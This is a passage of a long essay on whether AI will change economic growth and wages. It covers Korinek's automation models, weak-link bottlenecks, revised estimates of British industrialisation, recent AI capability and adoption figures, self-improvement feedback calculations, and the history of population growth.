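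In one of Korinek's simulations, almost all the gains go to workers until machines do about 80 percent of tasks, and then wages plunge. Korinek presents the 80 percent figure as the result of particular assumptions, so it should not be read as a forecast of the actual threshold. The view is hard to test because wages in such an economy would rise faster than before until shortly before they fell. Ten good years for workers would therefore not refute Korinek.

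### Workers and horses

In 1983 Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted that workers would lose their role in production as farm horses had when tractors arrived. The history of horses fits Korinek's account well. The United States had about 4 million horses and mules in 1840 and more than 20 million in 1900. Railways had replaced horses on long routes, but they brought so much freight to the stations that horses had far more to haul over the last few miles. In 1900 a person could reasonably have concluded that engines create work for horses. Petrol engines then took over the short journeys and the ploughing, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left.

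The work horses did became worth less than their hay and stabling, even though they could pull carts as well as before. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that the same could happen to people. If companies could add AI workers faster than buildings and equipment, equipment would be scarce and labour cheap. Technical progress might offset this for a time by making labour more productive. In the long run, progress would probably slow, and land and energy, which investment can't expand, would become the limit.

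Some economists reply that people would always find work because of comparative advantage. Even if machines did every task better, a machine busy with one task could not do another, so companies would still gain by leaving some tasks to people. This is correct, but it only means that the wage would be above zero. If a worker saves a company ten cents' worth of computing, the company will pay at most ten cents for the work.

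*AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* disputes predictions like Leontief's, but acknowledges that the idea has a long history and convinces many people. That history should also make people suspicious of the idea, since new machines have so often left workers still needed. But in those cases there were still many things that only people could do.

The comparison leaves out that people, unlike horses, can own shares in the machines or vote to tax the companies that own them. Workers can also earn as much as before from a smaller share of income. Tabarrok (2026) points this out in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, using the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. In that scenario, output is about 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and labour gets about 45 percent of it instead of 60. Since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.6, workers as a group earn almost exactly what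 they would have earned without AI. However, the scenario stops well short of full automation, and if labour's share kept falling towards zero, output would have to grow without limit to make up for it.

### AI that improves AI

Unlike the steam engine, AI may be able to design better versions of itself, which would begin the intelligence explosion that Good described. In Korinek's version, better software and more hardware both increase the supply of AI labour, some of which then goes into improving software and hardware. According to Cole, Korinek warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years.

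Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the explosive growth that is supposed to follow. In a model by Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months. Thorstad says this claim needs very strong evidence, because the growth has to continue while intelligence increases by several orders of magnitude. A few years of rapid progress would not show that growth will continue for that long. A 1960 model similarly projected that world population would reach infinity in 2026, but the population is only a little over 8 billion.

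His most substantial reason for expecting a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the fish near the surface are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind this fell by a factor of eighteen.

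The example of chips also supports the other side. Chips kept improving because companies added enough people and money to offset the eighteenfold fall. AI that could do the research might increase the effort much faster than hiring ever did. Roodman had made the general point that spending can grow faster than difficulty, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, quantify it using an estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 25 percent.

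Suppose first that investment can add machines but not workers, and that doubling the machines alone raises output by 23 percent, a typical figure. Doubling research effort as well improves technology enough to raise output another 25 percent, which brings it to about 1.5 times its original level (1.23 × 1.25). Output less than doubles when investment doubles, so growth cannot keep speeding up by itself. Now suppose that AI can replace labour, so that investment can double every input. Output doubles because of the inputs and rises another 25 percent because of the better technology, reaching 2.5 times its original level. Investment can then more than double, and each round of growth is faster than the last. Population growth once supplied the extra labour needed for this feedback, and AI would supply it again.

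Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument does not require new ideas. They estimate that about $15,000 of hardware can do as much calculation as a human brain. If AI software used that hardware as efficiently as the brain does, an economy that saved a fifth of its output could grow by more than 30 percent a year just by building digital workers. Their third argument is that very rapid automation could cause a surge in output, perhaps a temporary one. After considering nine objections, they give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against placing much confidence in this figure because it relies on applying models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

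These arguments do not refute Thorstad, but they mostly do not depend on the claim he disputes, that machines will become vastly more intelligent than people. In a footnote, he sets aside weaker economic claims, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously. Billions of digital workers of ordinary ability could transform the economy even if no machine became much cleverer than a person. Thorstad's doubts therefore weaken the case for an intelligence explosion more than they weaken Korinek's argument about labour.

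### Why a few remaining tasks could hold back growth

Many economists expect much slower growth because production depends on many different tasks, and a shortage in one limits total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the limiting tasks weak links. If one seal on a rocket fails, having perfect parts elsewhere doesn't help.

In the general formula, output Y depends on the amounts Y₁, Y₂ and so on that each task produces, on the weight a of each task, and on the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another:

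Y = (a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Take ten tasks of equal weight, each producing one unit, and set σ to 0.5. The exponents then become −1, and the formula simplifies to

1/Y = 0.1/Y₁ + 0.1/Y₂ + … + 0.1/Y₁₀.

Y starts at 1. Suppose AI then raises productivity in nine of the ten tasks, while people keep doing the tenth as before.

| Productivity in the nine automated tasks | Total output |
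|---|---|
| unchanged | 1 |
| 10 times higher | 5.3 |
| 100 times higher | 9.2 |
| 1,000 times higher | 9.9 |
| unlimited | 10 |

If AI has unlimited productivity on the first nine tasks, their terms in the sum fall to zero. This leaves 1/Y = 0.1, so output can rise at most tenfold. If AI can do the tenth task too, the last term also falls to zero and output has no upper limit.

The ceiling depends heavily on the assumptions. If the people from the nine automated tasks move to the tenth and do it equally well, that task gets ten times the labour and output can rise a hundredfold. With an elasticity of 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the ceiling without that move is only about 2.7 times the original output. With an elasticity of 1, there is no ceiling, even if AI does only one of the tasks.

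A ceiling on output also doesn't determine how fast the economy reaches it. An economy that reached the tenfold limit in twenty years would have grown by more than 12 percent a year, about twice as fast as the United States has ever grown for that long. People who argue from bottlenecks that AI will have ordinary effects therefore have to say how many tasks will resist automation, and for how long. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly complain that objections based on land or the laws of physics seldom include a calculation of how much growth those limits would allow.

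Weak links also affect who earns the money. In the example, the tenth task becomes so valuable that almost all income goes to the people who do it. Jones and Tonetti's model has the same long-run result. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero, and if machines can do every task, it rises to 100 percent. Similarly, horses would have become very valuable if they could have done one essential farm job that tractors couldn't. The early plunge in wages in Korinek and Suh's model does not contradict this, because it happens when automation displaces workers faster than firms can build the machines that would make the remaining work valuable.

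Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on the American economy since 1950. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving at their old ones, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have been lost. But they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines took over and when. They rightly call this measurement "heroic", because if ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate was twice the true rate, the minimum gap between the two rates of improvement shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1.

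They then simulated two futures in a preliminary version of the paper. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Weak links delay this explosion for decades. This second simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the real rate, so its dates are best read as years since such a change began.

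In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to weak links. The blogger Bayesian Investor shows how large the gap is in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). He expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. Korinek thinks bottlenecks will slow growth but will shift over time. People can work around a shortage, for example by using less energy for the same result, and investors will spend more on automating the remaining human tasks as those tasks become more valuable.

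The best evidence for weak links is that computers improved so much while the economy improved so little. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* says that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times more productive. Computers could do only a narrow range of tasks, so human work strongly limited the gains from them. That record can't show how many tasks will still limit the gains if machines learn to do what people do.

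### New specialities

David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts that there is a fixed list of human tasks for machines to work through, and expects new specialities to keep appearing. With three colleagues, he compared the job titles that the US Census Bureau recorded over eight decades and found that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. Some of the new titles, such as wind turbine technician, came directly from new technology. Others, such as sommelier, came from people having more money to spend.

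This is strong evidence against predictions of mass unemployment that rest on counting the current jobs AI could do. A similar count in 1940 would have missed most of the work people did in 2018. But the same study found that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly since about 1980, without a matching increase in the creation of new work. The people who lose their jobs also may not get the new ones. In Persuasion's *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal*, an interview about American workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports, Autor says rapid change leaves scars when it destroys jobs that people had built careers on.

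Autor's evidence also does not explain why the new jobs went to people. When engineers first put up large wind turbines, no machine could climb the tower, find a fault and repair it, but an electrician could learn to in months. People have always been the quickest learners available. Korinek defines the AI he has in mind as able to do even cognitive tasks that do not exist yet. If such a system learned each new speciality before schools could train people in it, new specialities would keep appearing without creating many jobs.

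Some jobs might survive anyway because customers want a person. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. Rewiring is included because it is hard for robots, and better robots would be able to do it. Sport is different, since spectators want to see people compete. Chess still has professional players, although computers have been better than the best of them since the late 1990s. But there are few chess professionals, so a preference for human work could sustain employment across a whole economy only if people spent a large part of their income on such work.

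### When history would stop being a guide

AI would first have to take over physical work before the history of mechanisation stopped being a guide to work and wages. Korinek estimates that only 10 to 20 percent of the economy is purely cognitive, so even superhuman office software would leave people a part in most work. Robots would have to be good enough to do the rest, and cost less to build and power than the wages they replaced. The machines would also have to learn new tasks about as quickly as people do, or people would move into new specialities, as they did after 1940. And customers would have to accept machines in most of the jobs where they now deal with a person.

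History would stop being a guide to the pace of invention only if AI did every stage of research without people, including running experiments and building chip factories, and its research effort grew faster than ideas became harder to find. This could happen while most people still had jobs, if the research needed only a small part of the world's labour. Machines could also replace most workers while research kept slowing down, because running a warehouse or an office does not require new discoveries.

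The conditions for replacing workers could also be met in one occupation decades before they are met in the rest. Displaced workers could then find other jobs, so the old pattern would still apply to the economy as a whole, but it would not predict wages in the occupation they had left.

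## How fast industrialisation was, and how fast AI is moving

People on every side of the argument use Britain's industrialisation as their benchmark for a fast or slow transformation. Since the 1960s, economic historians have sharply lowered their estimates of Britain's early growth. How fast AI is moving by comparison depends on the measure. Its abilities are improving very quickly, firms are adopting it at a more moderate pace, and output has so far grown at an ordinary rate.

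### From take-off to gradual acceleration

In 1960 the economist W. W. Rostow described Britain's "take-off", a spurt of about twenty years at the end of the eighteenth century that he thought had made growth permanent. Two years later, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates of national output that also showed fast growth. By their figures, output per worker grew by 1.3 percent a year between 1800 and 1830, a total increase of almost half.

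In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley argued that such estimates gave too much weight to cotton and the few other industries that were changing fast. Suppose cotton output grows by 6 percent a year and everything else by 1 percent. Total output grows by 2 percent a year if cotton is a fifth of the economy, but by only 1.25 percent if it is a twentieth. Slower growth during the Industrial Revolution also implied that growth had started earlier. Historians know mid-nineteenth-century output fairly well, so if growth before then was slow, Britain must already have been richer in 1750 than they had thought.

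In a 2015 book, Stephen Broadberry and four colleagues published annual estimates going back to 1270. Crafts (2020) used them in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* to recalculate growth for that period. The table gives his results in percent a year. It shows a range for total factor productivity because Crafts calculated it in two ways, once from the quantities of labour, capital and land and once from what each earned. The two would agree if the data were perfect.

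| Period | Total output | Output per worker | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770–1800 | 1.2 | 0.43 | 0.32–0.35 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.6 | 0.31 | 0.38–0.54 |
| 1830–1860 | 2.3 | 0.92 | 0.64–0.83 |

Output per worker grew by a little under 0.4 percent a year from 1770 to 1830, or about 25 percent over the sixty years. Between 1800 and 1830 it rose by about 10 percent, whereas Deane and Cole estimated a rise of almost half. Total output grew much faster, mostly because there were many more workers.

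Crafts gives two main reasons why famous inventions had so little effect for so long. First, they affected only a small part of the economy. Textiles, metals and machine-making employed 13.4 percent of workers even in 1851, while farming and most services apart from transport had changed little. Second, the inventions needed many small improvements before they were worth much. Alessandro Nuvolari and Valentina Tartari ranked the English patents of 1702 to 1841 by importance and found that half of the most important dated from before 1795. But half of all the patents came after 1823, when many people were working out how to use the earlier ideas. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, a later review by Crafts (2021), concludes that recent research confirms a gradual acceleration rather than a take-off.

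These figures support the view that a major technology takes decades. How far they apply to AI depends on whether the same causes would slow it down. AI can in principle be used in far more of the economy than a spinning machine could. Crafts thinks the follow-up improvements took so long partly because British science and engineering were still weak by later standards, a problem AI developers don't have.

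### England since 1250

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, went further back, using a method that needs only wages and population. They started from a simple account of what a worker earns in a farming economy:

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α

Here W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the amount of land, which is fixed, and L is the number of workers. α determines how much wages fall as more people work the same land. If α is one half and the population halves, wages rise by about 41 percent, even though productivity hasn't changed.

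Between 1300 and 1450, plague cut England's population by about half, and real wages rose a great deal. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost back to their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more. During the seventeenth century, however, wages began to rise above what they had previously been at the same population size, so productivity must have started to grow.

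The three economists needed α to work out A for each decade from the wage and the population. They estimated α from the Black Death, which changed the population suddenly and for reasons unrelated to wages. They also estimated it from a full model in which wages affect population growth, and got similar results.

"When Did Growth Begin?", by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, finds no productivity growth in England before 1600, about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. At 2 percent a decade, productivity takes two centuries to rise by about half. Broadberry's series shows slow growth in income per head from as early as 1270. Both findings can be right, because income per head can rise without productivity growth, as when a plague leaves survivors with more land each.

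The first version of *When Did Growth Begin?* showed a much larger acceleration around 1810. Its summary, reproduced in a Marginal Revolution blog post of the same name (2021), put growth at a modest 4 percent a decade from 1600 to 1810, followed by a rapid acceleration. A later draft gave 3 percent a decade up to 1760 and 6 percent afterwards. The journal version by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) gives the 2 percent figure.

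The estimated size of the break in productivity growth depends heavily on how a model treats land. Before coal, people got most of their energy from land, as firewood or as fodder for animals. Steam power made land less important, and a model that leaves this out counts the effect as a burst of productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues account for it, and attribute much of the faster growth in output to the declining role of land. But escaping the limits of land was a large part of industrialisation, so productivity figures that exclude it understate how much changed.

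The method also assumes that employers in medieval England paid workers the value of what an extra worker produced, which Bouscasse and colleagues call a strong assumption. They find that productivity across the whole economy rose by 96 percent between 1500 and 1850. Robert Allen estimates that it rose by 162 percent in farming alone over the same period, while in Gregory Clark's series English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth.

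If growth began around 1600, it began well before Watt's engine, which is evidence against any account in which a single invention starts a new era. The early start fits Hanson's suggestion that a new growth mode can remain a small part of the old economy for a long time. It does not settle his dispute with Roodman, because the estimates are also consistent with the very slow medieval growth in Kremer's figures.

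### The fastest growth on record

Growth sped up as industrialisation went on, but income per head still took decades to double. Robert Gordon (2012), in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, followed income per head from 1300 to 2007 in the country at the economic frontier, using Britain until 1906 and the United States afterwards. In 2005 dollars, income tripled from about $1,150 to $3,450 over the five centuries to 1800, then took more than another century to reach $6,350 in 1906. The fastest doubling, from about $8,000 to $16,000, took 28 years, from 1929 to 1957. That is about 2.5 percent a year, the fastest rate over any long period. *Slower U.S. Growth in the Long- and Medium-Run* (Gordon, 2015) puts average American growth from 1890 to 2007 at 2.1 percent a year.

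Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers never raised growth in the leading economy above 2.5 percent a year for a whole generation. Explosive growth, as Davidson defines it, would be more than ten times as fast. The 2.5 percent figure is probably the best single number in support of the view that AI will have ordinary effects.

The limit does not apply to countries behind the frontier. South Korea's income per head grew several times as fast as the frontier's for decades, because it could adopt methods that other countries had already developed. Firms and workers can therefore reorganise much faster than the frontier record suggests when they have enough new methods to adopt. If the leading economy grew slowly because people could invent only so much each year, AI that sped up invention would ease that constraint. But Korean firms also knew that the methods worked and could see how foreign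 firms had organised themselves around them, whereas firms adopting AI do not yet have a fully adapted company to copy.

Gordon also notes that measured growth was oddly slow between 1906 and 1928, when American cities were getting electricity, cars and running water. He suspects that measurement problems explain some of this. In 1885 the average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water, and the end of that labour hardly appears in national income. If AI mainly improved life in ways that people don't pay for, official figures could miss much of that improvement too.

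### What AI systems can do

AI ability has no natural unit, so researchers build their own measures. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In 2025, METR estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and its later measurements suggest that the doubling has sped up.

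*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of the causes of this progress. One common estimate is that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. Training a model to the standard of OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 700 times less computing power in 2026 than in 2019, when GPT-2 was released. Meanwhile, the world's AI computing capacity doubled about every seven months.

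These figures describe a machine, so the efficiency of steam engines is a better comparison than British output per worker, which describes a whole economy. Engineers took about two centuries to improve steam engines' efficiency fifteenfold, so this part of steam's history is a poor precedent for AI.

On Epoch's index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025. A tenfold increase in training computation typically adds about 15 points, so without better methods, Anthropic would have needed roughly twelve times the computation to get this improvement.

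Test results are a weaker guide to useful work than their growth rates suggest. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with improving AI itself, from broad ones, which help with most other work. Computers can check automatically whether a program runs faster, so developers can train a system on millions of attempts. Business strategies and diagnoses are harder to check. AI could therefore improve very fast at programming and mathematics but much more slowly at work that makes up more of the economy.

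### Whether AI research now feeds itself

The case for very fast change relies most on AI speeding up AI research. Both Anthropic and OpenAI say this is happening. Anthropic says its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 percent of the time. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

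These figures come from companies assessing their own products, and none directly measures research. A hundredfold increase can start from almost nothing, and more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. Staff at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is half the increase in lines of code. Cunningham and colleagues think even this estimate is very likely too high. One good reason for doubt is that experienced programmers in a METR experiment with AI tools from early 2025 took longer when they used AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

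Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI would go on improving at an increasing rate even with no more researchers or computing power. Their calculation follows one trip around the loop:

- Methods that are 1 percent more efficient raise a model's score on Epoch's index by about 0.065 points.
- The better model makes research more productive. If a whole point is worth 15 percent more research effort, 0.065 points are worth about 1 percent.
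- In the past, research effort and the efficiency of methods have both roughly tripled each year, so 1 percent more effort goes with another 1 percent of efficiency.

At 15 percent a point, the loop returns exactly what went into it, so progress continues at a steady rate. Above 15 percent, the loop speeds up by itself, and below 15 percent, it gradually runs down unless companies keep adding people and chips.

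Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure by spreading the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic over the 16 points between the two Claude models. This comes to about 9 percent a point, which is below the threshold. Reaching it would have required a gain of around tenfold. METR's survey of technical workers found a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply 2 to 4 percent a point.

The 9 percent is an average over a period when the effect was probably rising, so the effect of the latest models may be larger. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the efficiency of methods triples each year, but they also cite an estimate that it grows tenfold. With that estimate, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7 percent, and 9 percent would already be enough for the loop to sustain itself. But research effort has recently been growing faster than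 the formula assumes, which would raise the threshold. I therefore read the result as weak evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration in 2026, and as no evidence against one in 2028.

Even a strong feedback loop could stall for lack of computing power. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. If each new idea needs a large experiment, a company with a million automated researchers would still have to wait for chips. Local opposition also makes it harder to build data centres to house the chips, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

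The evidence on research so far favours neither extreme. AI is progressing far faster than any earlier general-purpose technology did, but its pace seems to depend on companies spending more every year, and could slow if spending stopped growing.

### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share that did rising from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in late September and early October 2026. At that pace, half of American firms would use AI by about the end of 2029, some seven years after ChatGPT's release. Electric motors took nearly three times as long to go from under 5 percent of factory power to half.

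AI use varies a great deal by industry, and also by firm size. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), about 40 percent of information-sector firms used AI in the spring, compared with about 14 percent of retailers. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the same survey that about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by early October, compared with 23 percent of those with fewer than five.

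Estimates of AI adoption depend on whether one counts firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the turn of the year. Because large firms were more likely to use it, those firms employed 32 percent of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) cites a survey of individuals in which 41 percent said they used generative AI for work. Some of them were probably using it without their employer's knowledge.

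These figures are hard to compare over time because the Census Bureau has changed the wording of its question. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and in August of that year only about 12 percent of the largest firms said yes. A widely shared chart at the time seemed to show that large companies were giving up on AI. The Bureau now asks about "any business function", which includes drafting emails, and the share of large firms saying yes on that question has risen steadily from about 30 percent in February. On 19 October 2026 an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the wording, so the next results may not be comparable either.

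Firms seem to predict their own AI use fairly well. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9 percent of firms expected at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and about that share were using it by the end of June. In the spring of 2026, between 20 and 23 percent expected to be using it six months later, and the actual share was slightly higher. Firms do not appear to be planning a sudden jump in AI use.

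The Census Bureau counts a firm as an AI user if one employee asked a chatbot one question, whereas a factory owner had to buy a motor to use electricity. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small businesses that had been through its training programme, so they are more ambitious than most. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86 percent used AI but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their main operations, and 84 percent of the users had not changed the size of their workforce. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people try a technology early and reorganise around it late. But first use of AI has spread faster than the history of electricity would suggest.

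### What has happened to output

Output has changed least. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, American output per hour rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports an annualised rate of 3.6 percent for that quarter alone, but single-quarter figures are unreliable. The Bureau had just revised the previous quarter's from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. Since the end of 2019, growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. The extra 0.7 percentage points a year are about as large as information technology's contribution in its early years. But the period began three years before ChatGPT, so AI can explain only part of the gain.

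Company executives report much the same. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 percent over the next three years.

This favours the view that AI will spread like steam and electricity. Rapid progress in the models does not refute that view, because a better test score does not remove the obstacles to adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Better models could still speed up adoption indirectly, for instance by becoming reliable enough that nobody has to check their work, but measures of ability alone can't show whether that is happening.

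Slow growth in output does not refute the view that AI could cause explosive growth either. Korinek and other economists who take this view seriously expect such growth only after machines can do nearly all tasks, and nobody claims that they can yet. Someone who had judged the steam engine by British output per worker in 1830 would have seriously underestimated it.

An article from The Economist, which Infobae published in Spanish in May 2026, proposes a clearer test. If AI were about to break with historical patterns, income per head in the United States would grow by more than Gordon's 2.5 percent a year, while profits rose and real wages lagged behind. The shift from wages to profits may already be visible. Over the year to the third quarter, real hourly pay rose by 1.0 percent, less than half as much as productivity, and labour's share of output fell to 53 percent, the lowest since the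 series began in 1947. However, that share had been falling since long before chatbots. Confirming the growth prediction would take several years of unusually fast growth, because the American economy has often exceeded 2.5 percent for a year or two and then slowed.

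## Why population growth stopped accelerating

World population grew by 2.1 percent in 1968, the fastest rate on record according to David Roodman's account for Open Philanthropy. The growth rate has roughly halved since. Until about 1800, most growth in world output came from population growth, so the slowdown ended the longest-running part of the acceleration that Kremer, Hanson and Roodman tried to explain. It came while food was generally becoming more plentiful. Many people who expect explosive growth from AI accept that smaller families broke the old feedback loop between population and ideas, but think machines could restore it.

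### How a Malthusian economy works

In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that population always tends to outgrow the food supply. In a Malthusian economy, when people are better off, they marry earlier and have more children, and fewer of them die of hunger and disease. The population therefore grows until income falls back to its old level, as in Kremer's model.

In a hypothetical village of 1,000 people with a fixed amount of land, 35 people are born and 35 die each year. When a better plough raises everyone's income, births rise to 37 a year and deaths fall to 32, so the village grows by 0.5 percent a year. At that pace it would have about 1,280 people after fifty years, but growth slows before then because each new family has to farm a smaller plot or poorer soil. Income falls until births and deaths are equal again, leaving a larger population about as poor as before.

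This doesn't mean that everyone lived on the edge of starvation. Malthus distinguished "positive" checks on population, such as famine and disease, from the "preventive" check of marrying late or not at all. In early eighteenth-century England, women typically married at about 26 and a fair number never married. This kept births down, so the population stopped growing at a higher income than it would have if everyone had married at 18.

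England's population reached roughly 5 million around 1300 and again in the 1650s, and both times it stopped growing. Malthus's theory described the country's past fairly well, but it was ceasing to apply there when he published it.

### Britain's escape

Crafts estimates that the population grew about 0.36 percent a year between 1700 and 1770 and 1.13 percent a year between 1770 and 1820. At the first rate, a population doubles in about 190 years, and at the second in about 60. Models of the pre-industrial economy suggest that the population could grow a little under 0.5 percent a year without lowering real wages. At 0.5 percent, it would have grown 28 percent in the fifty years after 1770, but it grew about 75 percent. If the earlier relationship between population and wages had held, the extra people would have cut wages by about a quarter, but wages rose slightly.

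The growth had a Malthusian cause. Most of it came from more births, because people could find paid work younger and so married younger. By the early nineteenth century, the average bride was two or three years younger than a century before. Life expectancy also rose, but only by a few years.

Income did not fall back as it had before, because the country had several ways around its shortage of land. Farmers got more from each acre, coal replaced firewood that would have needed enormous forests, and merchants could pay for imported food with cotton cloth.

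Ireland, then part of the same kingdom, shows what could happen without that escape. Its population had also grown very quickly, to about 8.2 million in 1841, but it had little modern industry outside the north-east, and millions of people depended on potatoes. After blight destroyed the crop from 1845 onwards, about a million people died and at least as many emigrated. The 1851 census counted 6.6 million people. Historians dispute how overpopulated Ireland was, since the blight was new and the government's relief was badly inadequate. Still, rapid population growth alone clearly did not mean that a country had escaped.

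### Towns and the fall in deaths

Manchester grew from about 75,000 people in 1801 to about 300,000 in 1851, when the census found for the first time that half the people of England and Wales lived in towns. Most of the newcomers were young people from the countryside or from Ireland. The largest industrial towns were so unhealthy that they could hardly have grown without migration.

William Farr, who compiled the national statistics of deaths, calculated in the early 1840s that a baby born in rural Surrey could expect to live 45 years, compared with 37 in London and 26 in Liverpool. Wages were higher in the towns, so higher income no longer reliably brought a longer life. As more people moved from the countryside to the towns, average life expectancy could stay the same even if conditions slowly improved in both. It remained close to 41 years from the 1820s to the 1860s.

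Deaths then fell, first among older children and young adults and only from about 1900 among babies. The physician Thomas McKeown gave most of the credit to better food, because doctors could cure very few of the diseases that were becoming less deadly. The historian Simon Szreter gave more credit to town councils that borrowed money to build sewers and waterworks. London's 1866 cholera epidemic supports Szreter, because it was worst in the East End, the one large district not yet connected to the new sewers. But McKeown's main example was tuberculosis, which does not spread through water, so sewers can't explain the whole decline.

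This was the first half of the demographic transition, which the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) describes as the historic shift towards longer lives and smaller families. Population surges during the transition because deaths usually fall before births do. If a country has 40 births and 40 deaths a year per thousand people, and deaths drop to 15 while births stay the same, its population grows by 2.5 percent a year and doubles in 28 years. The size of the surge depends on how quickly deaths fall and how long births take to follow.

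The death rate fell gradually in Britain, so its population rarely grew by much more than 1.5 percent a year. Many poorer countries got vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides within a couple of decades of the Second World War, and some of their populations grew by more than 3 percent a year. According to Eberstadt, a political economist at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, world population rose from 1.6 billion to over 6 billion in the twentieth century, while life expectancy more than doubled.

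### Why people had fewer children

British couples who married in the 1860s had about six children on average, and those who married in the late 1920s had about two. Incomes rose throughout this period, so the most important relation in the Malthusian economy, that people had more children as they grew richer, had reversed.

One explanation for the fall in births is that parents no longer needed to have six children to see three or four grow up. This fits many countries, but it fits England only partly. Births there began to fall in the 1870s, yet about 150 of every 1,000 babies still died in their first year at the end of the century. Fewer older children were dying by then, so the explanation still partly holds. France fits less well, because French couples began having fewer children around the time of the Revolution, when mortality was still high.

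Economists tend to emphasise the cost of children. On this account, industrialisation itself lowered births by making skills more valuable. A seven-year-old in a cotton town of 1820 could earn wages. By the 1880s the law required children of that age to be in school, and employers were paying more for people who could read and keep accounts. Parents therefore had a reason to raise fewer children and spend more on each. Women's wages mattered too, because a mother who could earn a good wage gave up more income by staying at home.

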